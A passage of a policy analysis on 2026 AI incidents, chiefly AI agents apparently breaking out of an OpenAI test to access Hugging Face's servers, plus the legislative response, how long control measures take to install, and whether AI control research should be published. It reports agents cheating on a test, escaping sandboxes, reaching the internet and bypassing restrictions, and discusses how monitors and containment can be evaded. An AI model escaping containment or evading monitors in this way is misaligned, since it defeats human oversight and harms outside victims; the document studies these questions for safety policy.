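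Within days the effort had stalled. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that President Donald Trump still opposed regulation. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that there was almost no chance of acting before the November elections. Senator John Kennedy told them that passing an AI bill before then "would be impossible". He still asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which he presented as the only version that looked feasible soon. He sought unanimous consent, which is faster than the usual process but can be blocked by any one senator. Rand Paul blocked it the same day, as Touchberry (2026) reports in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*.

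In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and several proposals, but not the political conditions to act on them. The elections may have changed that. The Democrats won both chambers, and on 18 November they elected Lieu to the fourth-highest post in their House leadership. But Trump had promised before the vote to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws.

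| Bill | What it would do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Make developers keep the power to halt their systems, and let Homeland Security order them to use it | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Make developers install a way to shut systems down, under their own control | Rand Paul blocked it on 16 September |
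| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Set up federal oversight of advanced AI and limit what states may require | One sponsor outlined changes on 19 November, but no new text had followed by the end of the month |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Create national standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents | Introduced in the House |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until safety rules exist | Sponsors announced it in September |

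Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses.

It is too early to call this a failure, since the laws that followed the Exxon Valdez spill and the Grand Canyon collision each took more than a year to pass. But AI models become much more powerful in that time, which oil tankers and airliners did not, so a response that would be quick in other fields may come too late for AI.

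### A bill that would probably miss the breach

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the incident that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

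But the incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to third parties. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a structured test, and a model that OpenAI had not released was mainly responsible.

The exclusion might not apply here. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, and the second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released. The exclusion also has an obvious purpose. Companies run tests to provoke bad behaviour, and making them report all of it would overwhelm Homeland Security with paperwork and might discourage testing. But the drafters could have excluded only tests that stay inside the company and still required reports of those that harm outsiders.

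State laws have a similar gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose critical safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the version New York's legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. So a better rule had been available before July. A developer might not have to tell anyone about another break-in of the same size under either state law or the Kill Switch Act.

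This matters for the dispute about control measures because internal tests are what outsiders see least. If an incident leads to a law that doesn't cover internal testing, governments have acted on the warning without closing the gap it revealed.

### What the breach did not cause

Some of the policies that people now associate with the break-in predate it. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) notes that in June Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The same month, his administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. The government was worried about AI models' cyberattack skills before any of them attacked Hugging Face.

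The FRONTIER Act also began before the break-in. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft on 4 June. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a plan to put existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. The break-in led to Subramanyam's attempt to add containment rules, but not to the bill itself.

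In the autumn there were several other reasons to worry about AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Senators Hawley and Van Hollen wrote to OpenAI two days later, seven weeks after it had admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Both cited the break-in, but the resignation may well explain why they wrote when they did.

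In November a series of outages hit email, banking and air travel. Officials said that neither a cyberattack nor a hostile state caused them, but Giella reports that the outages still made people more afraid of depending on AI. Anyone who attributes the following winter's politics to the July break-in has to separate its effect from that of the outages.

Opinion polls could help show what changed if someone had asked the same question in June and again in August. Campaigners quote a figure from the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, which found just before the election that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. That figure does not help here, because the group's chief executive gave no earlier figure for comparison and hardly anyone would tell a pollster that they were against safety.

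The incident still had substantial effects. The Kill Switch Act, the letters of 3 August, the subject of Hawley's investigation, the push for containment rules and Anthropic's search of its own records all trace back to it fairly directly. But none of these is a law, and Anthropic's search may turn out to matter more than the rest.

### Earlier incidents that drew less response

Digital Spirits argues that little about the break-in was new, and that politicians had ignored several similar signs over the previous nine months.

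In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its model Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful spying operations. The story reached front pages, but a month later the urgency had gone and Congress had held only one hearing, which also covered quantum computing and cloud services.

The Mexican case did far more damage. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine government agencies, including the tax and electoral authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including some about victims of domestic violence, and took administrative control of Jalisco state's computer systems. In a related case at a city's water utility, the security company Dragos found that Claude had identified the physical control systems as a valuable target before the attackers showed any interest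 in them, but the attack on those systems failed.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had escaped a test environment and, without being told to, posted on public web pages. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page technical document. On 1 July the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from start to finish, but few people outside the specialist press noticed.

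| Incident | How much the AI did | Harm | Who told the public | Political response in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, November 2025 | 80–90% of the work | Several successful intrusions | Anthropic, prominently | One shared hearing |
| Mexican agencies, to February 2026 | About 75% | Hundreds of millions of stolen records | Lesser-known security companies | Very little |
| Mythos escape, April 2026 | Escaped and posted online unprompted | Very little | Anthropic, in a long document | Very little |
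| JadePuffer, July 2026 | Apparently all of it | Ransomware attack | A security company | Very little |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | All of it, unprompted | Limited | The victim, then OpenAI | Several bills, letters and an investigation |

The severity of the harm does not explain the difference. The Mexican attacks were the worst of the five for the people affected, yet they drew almost no reaction in Washington. The victims' nationality may have mattered, but JadePuffer and the Mythos escape got no more attention.

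The AI's autonomy is a better explanation, but it isn't sufficient, because Mythos and the agent behind JadePuffer also acted largely by themselves. A good story surely helps, since AIs conspiring to cheat on an exam and breaking in to get the answers are easier to remember than a graph. But the Mythos incident also made a good story, because the AI emailed a researcher at lunchtime.

Digital Spirits gives most weight to who announced the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves said that the July incidents mattered, whereas the public learned of the earlier ones from small security companies or a very long document. Within days, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that this was an "unprecedented incident" and "an important moment for AI safety". The espionage campaign doesn't fit this explanation well, since Anthropic announced it just as prominently and the attention lasted about a month. An announcement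 from an authoritative source can evidently bring an incident wide news coverage without leading lawmakers to address it in a bill.

Unlike the earlier incidents, the Hugging Face incident also combined an outside victim with an attack that no human had wanted. Spies directed the Chinese operation and a criminal directed the Mexican one, so people could blame them instead of the AI, much as Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. Mythos had no human accomplice, but it didn't break into anyone's company. After the Hugging Face attack, the victim demanded answers, and there was nobody to blame except the AI and its developer.

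Anthropic's three break-ins also had outside victims and no human attacker, and Anthropic disclosed them itself nine days after OpenAI's admission. Yet the subcommittee and the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. Digital Spirits suggests that OpenAI's case was more serious because its models had found a previously unknown flaw. The order of the disclosures may matter just as much. Kulveit expects a steady series of incidents to build pressure for action, but here the second company to disclose faced less pressure than the first. However, the August letters came only after Anthropic's disclosure, so the extra cases may have persuaded politicians that OpenAI's was not an isolated accident.

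The six cases differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered most, but they give some support to Kulveit's view that public incidents move politicians more than caught attempts do. The closest to a fair comparison is between the break-in and OpenAI's post of 20 July, which described its long-running model getting around restrictions inside the company. OpenAI disclosed the break-in the next day, and only the break-in led to a bill. But the break-in also pushed the earlier post out of the news, so nobody knows how politicians would have responded to the post in a quieter week.

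If presentation matters as much as Digital Spirits claims, companies and governments could make more use of the attempts they catch as warnings. The essay says people engineer warning shots by picking out an important incident and explaining it well. For example, Anthropic could have published a short, separate announcement about the Mythos escape in April, three months before the Hugging Face break-in.

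### The dispute over hype

Some critics object to how OpenAI presented the incident. Kate Klonick, a law professor, argues that the company described its own negligence as evidence of its models' power, and that politicians then set out to regulate the wrong thing. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), she writes that OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement", because a system that can hack a real company by accident must be impressive. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Klonick does not suggest that it staged the break-in, only that it took advantage of it afterwards.

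The argument draws on the historian Lee Vinsel's idea of "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. Someone who warns that AI is about to escape human control is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily capable. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, made a similar point to ABC News, saying that OpenAI has always described its models as dangerous and that investors take this to mean the models are powerful.

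For Klonick, a kill switch solves the problem of a machine that is too powerful, but the incident revealed a company that had reduced its own safeguards, set up its isolation badly and harmed an outsider, with no external oversight, no duty to disclose and no clear liability. The remedies would be dull: compulsory incident reports, independent audits of testing, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal tests. None of these requires anyone to believe that AI is about to go rogue. Klonick also worries that a bad rule would be hard to get rid of, like website cookie notices, which persist although they achieve little.

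Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, objected to kill switches for another reason. According to Giella, he said that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. The break-in partly supports his view. OpenAI's staff had the power to stop the test, but they let it continue after seeing an alert. Later they did not know that the agents had reached Hugging Face, so a kill switch would have been of little use to them.

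The Kill Switch Act is further evidence for Klonick, since it doesn't cover the kind of internal test in which the failure occurred. But Klonick overstates the contrast between kill switches and dull remedies. The same bill would also require companies to report incidents, which is one of the remedies Klonick lists, and the FRONTIER Act deals with audits and reporting too. Without the alarming version of the story, Congress might have ignored the dull remedies, as it did after the Mexican hacks.

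*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026), published in October, goes further. It argues that the agents neither cheated nor hacked, but were badly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server, and that panicked commentators did lasting damage by repeating the industry's account. Many people did reach strong conclusions in July, before OpenAI had released the details. But the agents took information they had no permission to see, which is a break-in even if the restrictions were weak.

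Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains instead that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. The security expert Bruce Schneier takes a position between the two. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he calls the incident a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity, but thinks that "the implications are real" and apply well beyond one company. Like the genie in a folk tale, a model may grant a request in a way nobody wanted.

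Schneier's reading fits the evidence best, and OpenAI moved towards it. At first OpenAI treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but by September it had concluded that misaligned models had driven the intrusion by resorting to forbidden methods when their tasks were hard. The agents tried to get out because they were misaligned and succeeded because they were carelessly isolated, so a law that dealt with only one of these causes would leave the other in place.

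### What people asked for afterwards

Most of the political response was demands for control measures. The Kill Switch Act concerns the power to halt AI systems. Subramanyam wanted rules on containment, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would have people monitor agents in real time and revoke their access. Only a minority, including Sanders, Casar and Soares, concluded that companies should stop making AI more capable. Soares told ABC News that the world should take the incident as a warning "to not make them smarter".

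Parts of the industry asked for more AI. On 27 July dozens of companies led by Nvidia, the chipmaker, announced an alliance to build openly available AI tools for defending against cyberattacks. Days earlier many of the same companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models that anyone can download. Perrigo explains in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that safety advocates feared such models because users can sometimes strip out their safeguards and they were only three to six months behind the models that had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, demanded details from OpenAI but also thanked its team and called the autonomous attack "quite mind-blowing".

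If public incidents usually lead to pressure to install control measures, a company that holds them in reserve for the sake of a warning accepts delay and danger before doing something it could have done at once. Waiting makes sense only if an incident would achieve more than the company could by itself, such as a law that binds careless rivals or limits on how capable models may become. Politicians proposed both in 2026, but Congress had enacted neither by the end of November.

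The year's events also suggest changing two inputs to the earlier model. OpenAI and Anthropic both had AI models break into outside organisations while safeguards were patchy in mid-2026, so the chance of a public incident without control looks higher than the 50% used earlier. Slow progress in Congress suggests that the chance of effective policy after an incident is below 40%. If the first figure rises to 90% and the second falls to 20%, early deployment is worthwhile when control directly removes more than about 6.5% of the risk, compared with 8.6% before. A federal law in 2027 that covered internal testing would be a good reason to raise the second figure again.

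## How long does it take to put control measures in place?

A company that holds control measures in reserve is betting that it can get them working before an AI system is able to cause a catastrophe. It wins the bet if the lead time, from the decision to install a measure until the measure works, is shorter than the notice, from that same decision until the danger arrives. Nobody can measure the notice in advance, but OpenAI published enough dates in the second half of 2026 to give a rough idea of the lead time.

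### What has to happen before a safeguard works

Deciding to put control measures in place can itself take weeks. A team at OpenAI saw signs of the agents' misconduct in late May, but the company only began stopping the tests on 19 July, nearly eight weeks later. It moved faster once it was expecting trouble. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyberattack skills, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools (other software that a model can operate). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. Waiting for that confirmation would have taken another 25 days.

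A measure held in reserve has already been built, at least in a general form, but fitting it to the company's own systems can still be slow. After the July break-in, OpenAI suspended research jobs in which models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, but then had to review each job to decide whether it could safely resume. Four weeks later, many were still waiting, although OpenAI had prioritized safety and alignment research.

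Isolating models is difficult partly because researchers build their work around whatever connections they have. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that the July test environment was never truly sealed, because the models could use a service for downloading software. She said nuclear plants often physically disconnect their systems from the internet. OpenAI eventually moved some way towards that. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes building an "offline world" for training and testing its models.

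The same post describes how OpenAI set its strongest models to attack its own containment. They found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate, which suggests that testing never really finishes. An OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do. A safeguard that held against the models available in spring needs testing again before anyone relies on it that autumn, so even measures held in reserve need upkeep.

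Staff have to learn what an alert means and what they may do about it. OpenAI's staff improved at this over the summer. In June, those on duty let a suspicious test continue, but on 20 September an employee responded within about three minutes of the alert. The automatic stop failed in the September incident, so the technology was slower than the staff. Experienced people also leave. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) lists four recent departures from OpenAI, including its head of safety systems and a former leader of its AI safety teams.

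The last step is correcting false alarms, which a company can do properly only once a monitor is watching real work. If a monitor wrongly raised a severe alert once in every 10,000 runs, it would produce about 14 false alerts over the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July, which a security team could handle. At one in 100, it would produce about 1,400. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, that error rate would either stop research constantly or lead people to dismiss alerts without checking them.

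### OpenAI's record from July to November

| Date in 2026 | Days since OpenAI admitted responsibility | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 0 | OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | 17 | It required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools |
| 18 August | 28 | It announced a two-week pause in one form of training |
| 20 September | 61 | An agent reached the internet and the automatic stop failed; a second pause began |
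| 1 October | 72 | The second pause ended |
| 23 October | 94 | OpenAI described its offline training environment |
| 9 November | 111 | It announced Control Room, its central system for halting models |
| 18 November | 120 | It described its safeguards from training to release |

The lead time is clearest for the power to halt. OpenAI did not have a reliable automatic stop on day 61, and it announced a central one, Control Room, on day 111. If Control Room works as described, the lead time was between two months and a little under four, counting from the admission. The later dates in the table are when OpenAI announced the safeguards, which may have been working earlier. For example, OpenAI's *Safety* page gives only the day the company announced Control Room.

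OpenAI spent heavily to move this fast. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety, and that it said the new protections came at "great cost". OpenAI also moved staff from other work. A company without a public scandal behind it would struggle to justify doing the same, and would probably take longer. But OpenAI was designing several measures at once in the middle of an investigation. A company with finished designs in reserve could skip some of that work, so it may need less than four months.

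The second pause is more worrying for anyone who plans to install safeguards at the last moment. OpenAI had spent two months tightening its systems and had restarted training under the new controls. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would notice if it did. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to run.) The monitoring worked, but OpenAI learned that its network restrictions had failed only because an agent tested them.

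During the second pause, OpenAI added blocking in two independent layers so that one mistake would no longer be enough to cause a failure (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. That is sensible, but it adds another step to the lead time.

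### How far AI advances in the meantime

A company installing safeguards has to prepare for models that will improve before it finishes. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and counts a model as able to complete the task if it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly software work.

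At that rate, task length doubles every 3.6 months, which is almost exactly the 111 days between OpenAI's admission and Control Room. If the best model could manage a day's work when the company decided to install a safeguard, it could manage two days' work by the time the safeguard was ready. Task length would triple over a lead time of six months and grow tenfold over a year.

The length of the tasks a model can complete is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at escaping, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained much of their capability by sharing discoveries with one another. AI progress may shorten the time needed to put control measures in place, since OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. That would speed up building and testing more than management decisions.

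METR's earlier assessment of agents inside four AI companies suggests how much notice a company might get. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents plausibly had the motive and the ability to start a small unauthorised operation. The assessment period ended on 16 March, and OpenAI's agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers 117 days later, on 11 July. A company that had started work on 16 March and matched OpenAI's later pace would barely have finished in time. METR published its report only in May, which left about two months. The companies that took part may have seen the findings sooner, but the time needed for the assessment clearly shortens the notice.

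This comparison shows only how much warning came before July's attack, which was a medium-sized incident and far from a catastrophe. A worse incident could come with more warning, or with less, since outside assessors would find less if the AI hid its abilities.

### Delaying the model to gain time

A company has some control over how much notice it gets, because it decides when to train its next model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

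That last point matters for the case for holding control measures in reserve. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused training after their summer incidents. It quoted Roon, a popular AI commentator, who hoped that next time companies would pause "before there's any absurd loss of control events". By November one company had done roughly that, although its staff surely still remembered the summer incidents.

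Six weeks is less than half the time task length takes to double, but long enough for it to grow by about 30%. OpenAI needed longer than that to get a reliable stop. Anthropic may have started from a better position, and "at least" means the delay could be longer, but a delay of about six weeks looks better suited to finishing safeguards that are already well advanced than to installing a set of measures held in reserve.

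According to Axios, Toner argued that pacing should mean companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. If every company did this, control measures held in reserve would nearly always be ready, because no dangerous model would exist until they were. Axios found no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would take that long, partly because of market pressure. Forlini reports that OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the critical level, and that OpenAI did pause but resumed before its network restrictions worked.

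Delaying a training run also does nothing about models that already exist. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage in July, during a test. The pause OpenAI announced in August covered training for models it meant to release, while smaller experiments continued. In September it also suspended testing and most tool use by its strongest models. Only the broader pause gives a company time to protect itself against the systems it is already running.

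### Adding lead time to the model

The earlier model of the two policies left out time. To include it, let s be the chance that measures held in reserve are working before they are needed, and let c be the whole share of the risk that control removes once it works. Holding back then leaves a risk of

R(1 − sc)(1 − pwr).

Early deployment still leaves R(1 − c)(1 − pdvr), as before. It is the better policy when

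c > pr(w − dv) / [(1 − pdvr) − s(1 − pwr)].

The table gives this threshold for the three sets of values used so far: the original ones, those revised after the 2026 incidents, and those chosen to fit Kulveit's outlook.

| Chance that reserved measures work in time (s) | Original values | Revised after 2026 | Kulveit's outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6% | 6.5% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 12% | 73% |
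| 0.9 | 49% | 41% | 93% |
| 1 | Never better | Never better | Never better |

If reserved measures are certain to be ready, holding them back is always better in this model, because the company loses no protection against catastrophe and keeps the chance that a public incident will bring better policy. (The model still doesn't count the harm done by the incident itself.) So the case for holding back depends heavily on being confident that s is high, especially for people who think control removes a lot of the risk. With the original values, someone who thinks control removes 20% of the risk should hold it back only if s is above about 62%, and the threshold rises to 91% for someone who thinks it removes half.

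Nobody knows the value of s, but we can calculate it under assumed conditions. Suppose the measures take four months to install, and the notice is equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve months. The measures are then installed in time in two thirds of cases. If a newly installed measure has an 80% chance of working when it is first needed, which may be optimistic given what happened in September, s is about 0.53. With the original values for everything else, early deployment is better if control removes more than about 17% of the risk. If the maximum notice is six months instead of twelve, s falls to about 0.27 and the threshold to about 11%.

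Reaching 90% confidence would therefore require a much shorter lead time, much longer notice or a very dependable promise to delay new models. OpenAI's record does not support that much confidence for measures a company has not yet installed.

### Installed and rehearsed but switched off

A company could try to shorten the lead time by installing its measures, rehearsing them, and leaving them off until models become more dangerous. Most of the building, installation and staff training would then be finished before the notice began. If this cut the lead time from four months to two weeks, the measures would be ready in time in about 96% of cases in the one-year example. With the same 80% chance of working, s would rise to about 0.77, and early deployment would be better only if control removed more than about 29% of the risk.

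This suits a halting system well, because such a system does nothing until someone uses it. Having one ready removes no warnings, and staff can practise with it on harmless jobs. According to 日本時事新聞, Control Room acts on the systems that run the models, so it works whether or not a researcher has written a stop function into a particular program. The company therefore doesn't have to refit it for every new project. If Control Room goes down, research jobs using the most advanced models stop producing output, which is safer than the failure OpenAI discovered in September.

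Isolation is much harder to keep in reserve. While it is off, researchers keep writing programs that use the connections it would cut, and someone has to adapt it to those programs later. A full rehearsal would require moving the real jobs into the sealed environment, which would mean turning isolation on. The company could test a copy, as OpenAI does when it has its models attack the boundaries, but that won't show which of several hundred research jobs will break. Leaving isolation off would also save little money, because the company would already have paid for the engineering.

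Monitoring looks easier to rehearse, since a company can run a monitor over old records and see what it would have caught. OpenAI did this after the break-in and found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the attack. Testing on old records also misses failures that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI built new tests for its long-running model from real incidents, which it could not have done without watching the model at work.

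In July, OpenAI came close to holding its monitors in reserve by accident. It had working monitors but had not applied them to the tests in which the attack began, and they did not help because nobody knew they were needed then. A company that switches off its monitoring loses its best way of learning that it needs its other measures, so it gets less warning. It could keep monitoring on and hold only the rest in reserve, but its staff would then have to decide what to do each time they saw an attack begin.

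## Should control research be published or kept secret?

Once researchers publish a control method, any developer can start using it, so publication can lead to early deployment even if the researchers would rather have waited. Keeping the method secret lets them choose when to use it, but prevents anyone else from using it, testing it or finding its mistakes.

### What rivals do with a published method

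People who think public incidents are useful have a reason to dislike publication, because it can make careless companies safer. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 while producing antisemitic posts. The author calls the episode "arguably great for safety" because people could point to it when they asked for stronger rules. They couldn't have done so if xAI had used other companies' published safety research to prevent it.

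The author lists this only as a possible benefit of secrecy, and the drawbacks look larger. Companies may release models that a rival's unpublished technique would have made safer. Research teams repeat one another's work, and outsiders have to guess which problems the companies have already solved.

Publishing control research doesn't guarantee that companies will use it, though. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that, in many cases, "internal safeguards have not been deployed". More published research won't help much if a company isn't using the safeguards it already has.

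A rough calculation shows how much depends on adoption. Suppose five companies each contribute equally to the risk, and one of them invents a control method. If it keeps the method secret, the method protects against a fifth of the risk it could have covered. If it publishes, a share *a* of the companies install the method, but AI systems or human attackers may learn from the paper, so the method keeps only a fraction *k* of its effect. Publishing is better when

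*ak* > 1/5.

If three of the five companies install the method, publishing is better as long as the method keeps more than a third of its effect. If only the inventor installs it, publishing does harm unless outside critics improve the method enough to make up for what attackers learn. Some real companies are more dangerous than others, and the most careless are probably the slowest to install anything, so *a* should weight each company by its share of the risk.

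Publishing could also speed up the race between companies. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness about science and code would bring competitors closer together, leaving the leader less room to pause and install controls. He made an exception for safety techniques, as long as sharing them did not reveal too much else. That condition can be hard to meet because, as a commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out, much of the companies' safety research concerns ways of supervising very capable AI systems, and those methods also help companies make better products.

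### What the companies withhold

People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much of its safety research it publishes. The LessWrong post quotes Calvin French-Owen, who wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published" and that it should publish more. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) was public. Both may be right, since French-Owen had mostly seen work on practical problems such as hate speech and abuse. But Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, and a former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish research that raised a problem without offering a solution.

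The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI. An Anthropic researcher told the post's author that staff were generally very free to publish, but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

Lack of time probably explains most of what stays unpublished. Also, a lot of safety work is engineering that its creators don't consider novel enough to write up. The author suggests some less innocent motives too, but admits that these are speculative. A company might want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready before its rivals if governments tighten the rules. It might also hide a safeguard that it considers too expensive, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company wasn't using it.

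Companies that make self-driving cars have been reluctant to share crash data for a similar reason. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry, who saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to privately share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The agreement does not appear to cover the safeguards themselves. In the discussion under *On closed-door AI safety research*, one reader warned that some industry bodies are powerful and others are little more than publicity, and said they had no idea which kind the forum was. The post's author conceded that they should have checked how well the forum worked before recommending it.

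### Two arguments for silence

The companies' reasons for secrecy have little to do with what an AI might read. In *Counter-productivity and suspicion*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2025) considers the possibility that an AI might read what people write about controlling it, and defends two arguments for not talking about the control problem at all. By the control problem he means the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of intellectual work, when its goals might conflict with ours.

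The counter-productivity argument for keeping control research secret is that a misaligned AGI could use published research to defeat the measures meant to control it.

Unlike the first argument, which concerns an AGI's capabilities, the argument from suspicion concerns its motives. It would apply even if the AGI learned nothing useful about any safeguard. Open discussion of how to confine and overpower AI systems may make humanity look threatening, which makes an AGI more likely to treat humanity as a threat.

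Stenseke considers objections to both arguments and finds them unsuccessful. But he claims only that the arguments give some reason for silence, which other reasons may outweigh. He then considers objections to the policy of silence itself, and reaches no firm conclusion about whether people should adopt it. He had sounded firmer in February 2025, when he wrote in the abstract of a talk, *First rule of the AI control problem*, that the two arguments "independently recommend" silence. He thinks the arguments probably extend to alignment research too, though less directly, and he recommends some topics that people can safely discuss whether or not they adopt the policy.

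Secrecy would work only if nearly all researchers kept to it, and it could protect only methods that nobody has published yet. Researchers have been publishing on AI control since 2023, and an AGI could read all of that work.

The argument from suspicion is harder to assess because it requires guessing how an unfamiliar mind would interpret our actions. An AI that read about safeguards might conclude that people are hostile. It might equally see the safeguards as ordinary precautions, as an honest cashier sees the camera over the counter. If an AI discovered secret safeguards, they could look worse to it than published ones.

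The researcher Alex Turner has raised a related worry, that an AI trained on text about AI systems behaving badly may come to behave that way. But he doubts that self-censorship by pessimists would make a difference among the trillions of words and word fragments in the training data. If Turner is right, the argument from suspicion is weaker too, since the training data would still include novels about robot uprisings even if researchers stayed silent. His point does little to weaken the argument from counter-productivity, because an AI needs to find an accurate description of a safeguard only once.

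Turner suggests filtering such text out of the training data, so that people could read it without the AI being trained on it. However, every developer would have to do this, and an agent with internet access could still look the material up.

### Which AI systems would learn anything

Published work on control would help some AIs more than others. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Writing about human attackers, they argue that those who gain most can apply the research but could not have discovered it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

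The same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI. A weak model couldn't do much with a description of a safeguard, and a superintelligence could probably work the safeguard out for itself. The systems in between would gain the most from reading about it, and control measures have the best chance of containing those same systems. The argument that publishing is counterproductive is therefore strongest where control is most useful, which weakens the case for publishing everything.

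But keeping a method from the public doesn't necessarily keep it from the AI. The models that OpenAI uses to attack its own containment measures have studied those measures far more closely than any outside reader could. Companies also want AI to do more of their security work, which means showing it more about how their systems are protected.

A company can find out how much a safeguard depends on secrecy by telling a model about it and testing whether it still works. If it does, publication would do little harm, at least until a more capable model arrives. If the safeguard fails the test, the company has been relying on the AI not finding out about it.

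Shevlane and Dafoe give one reason to keep a working monitoring system private. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, along with a system for detecting its articles. When they used the detector to filter the articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Anyone with a copy of a detector can use it the same way to select whatever it misses. So researchers might publish the case for monitoring, and how well a monitor performs, without releasing the monitor itself.

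### The comparison with software flaws

Computer security has a well-established compromise between publication and secrecy. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then makes the flaw public. The delay is often about a month. OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2019 when it temporarily held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that generates text, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

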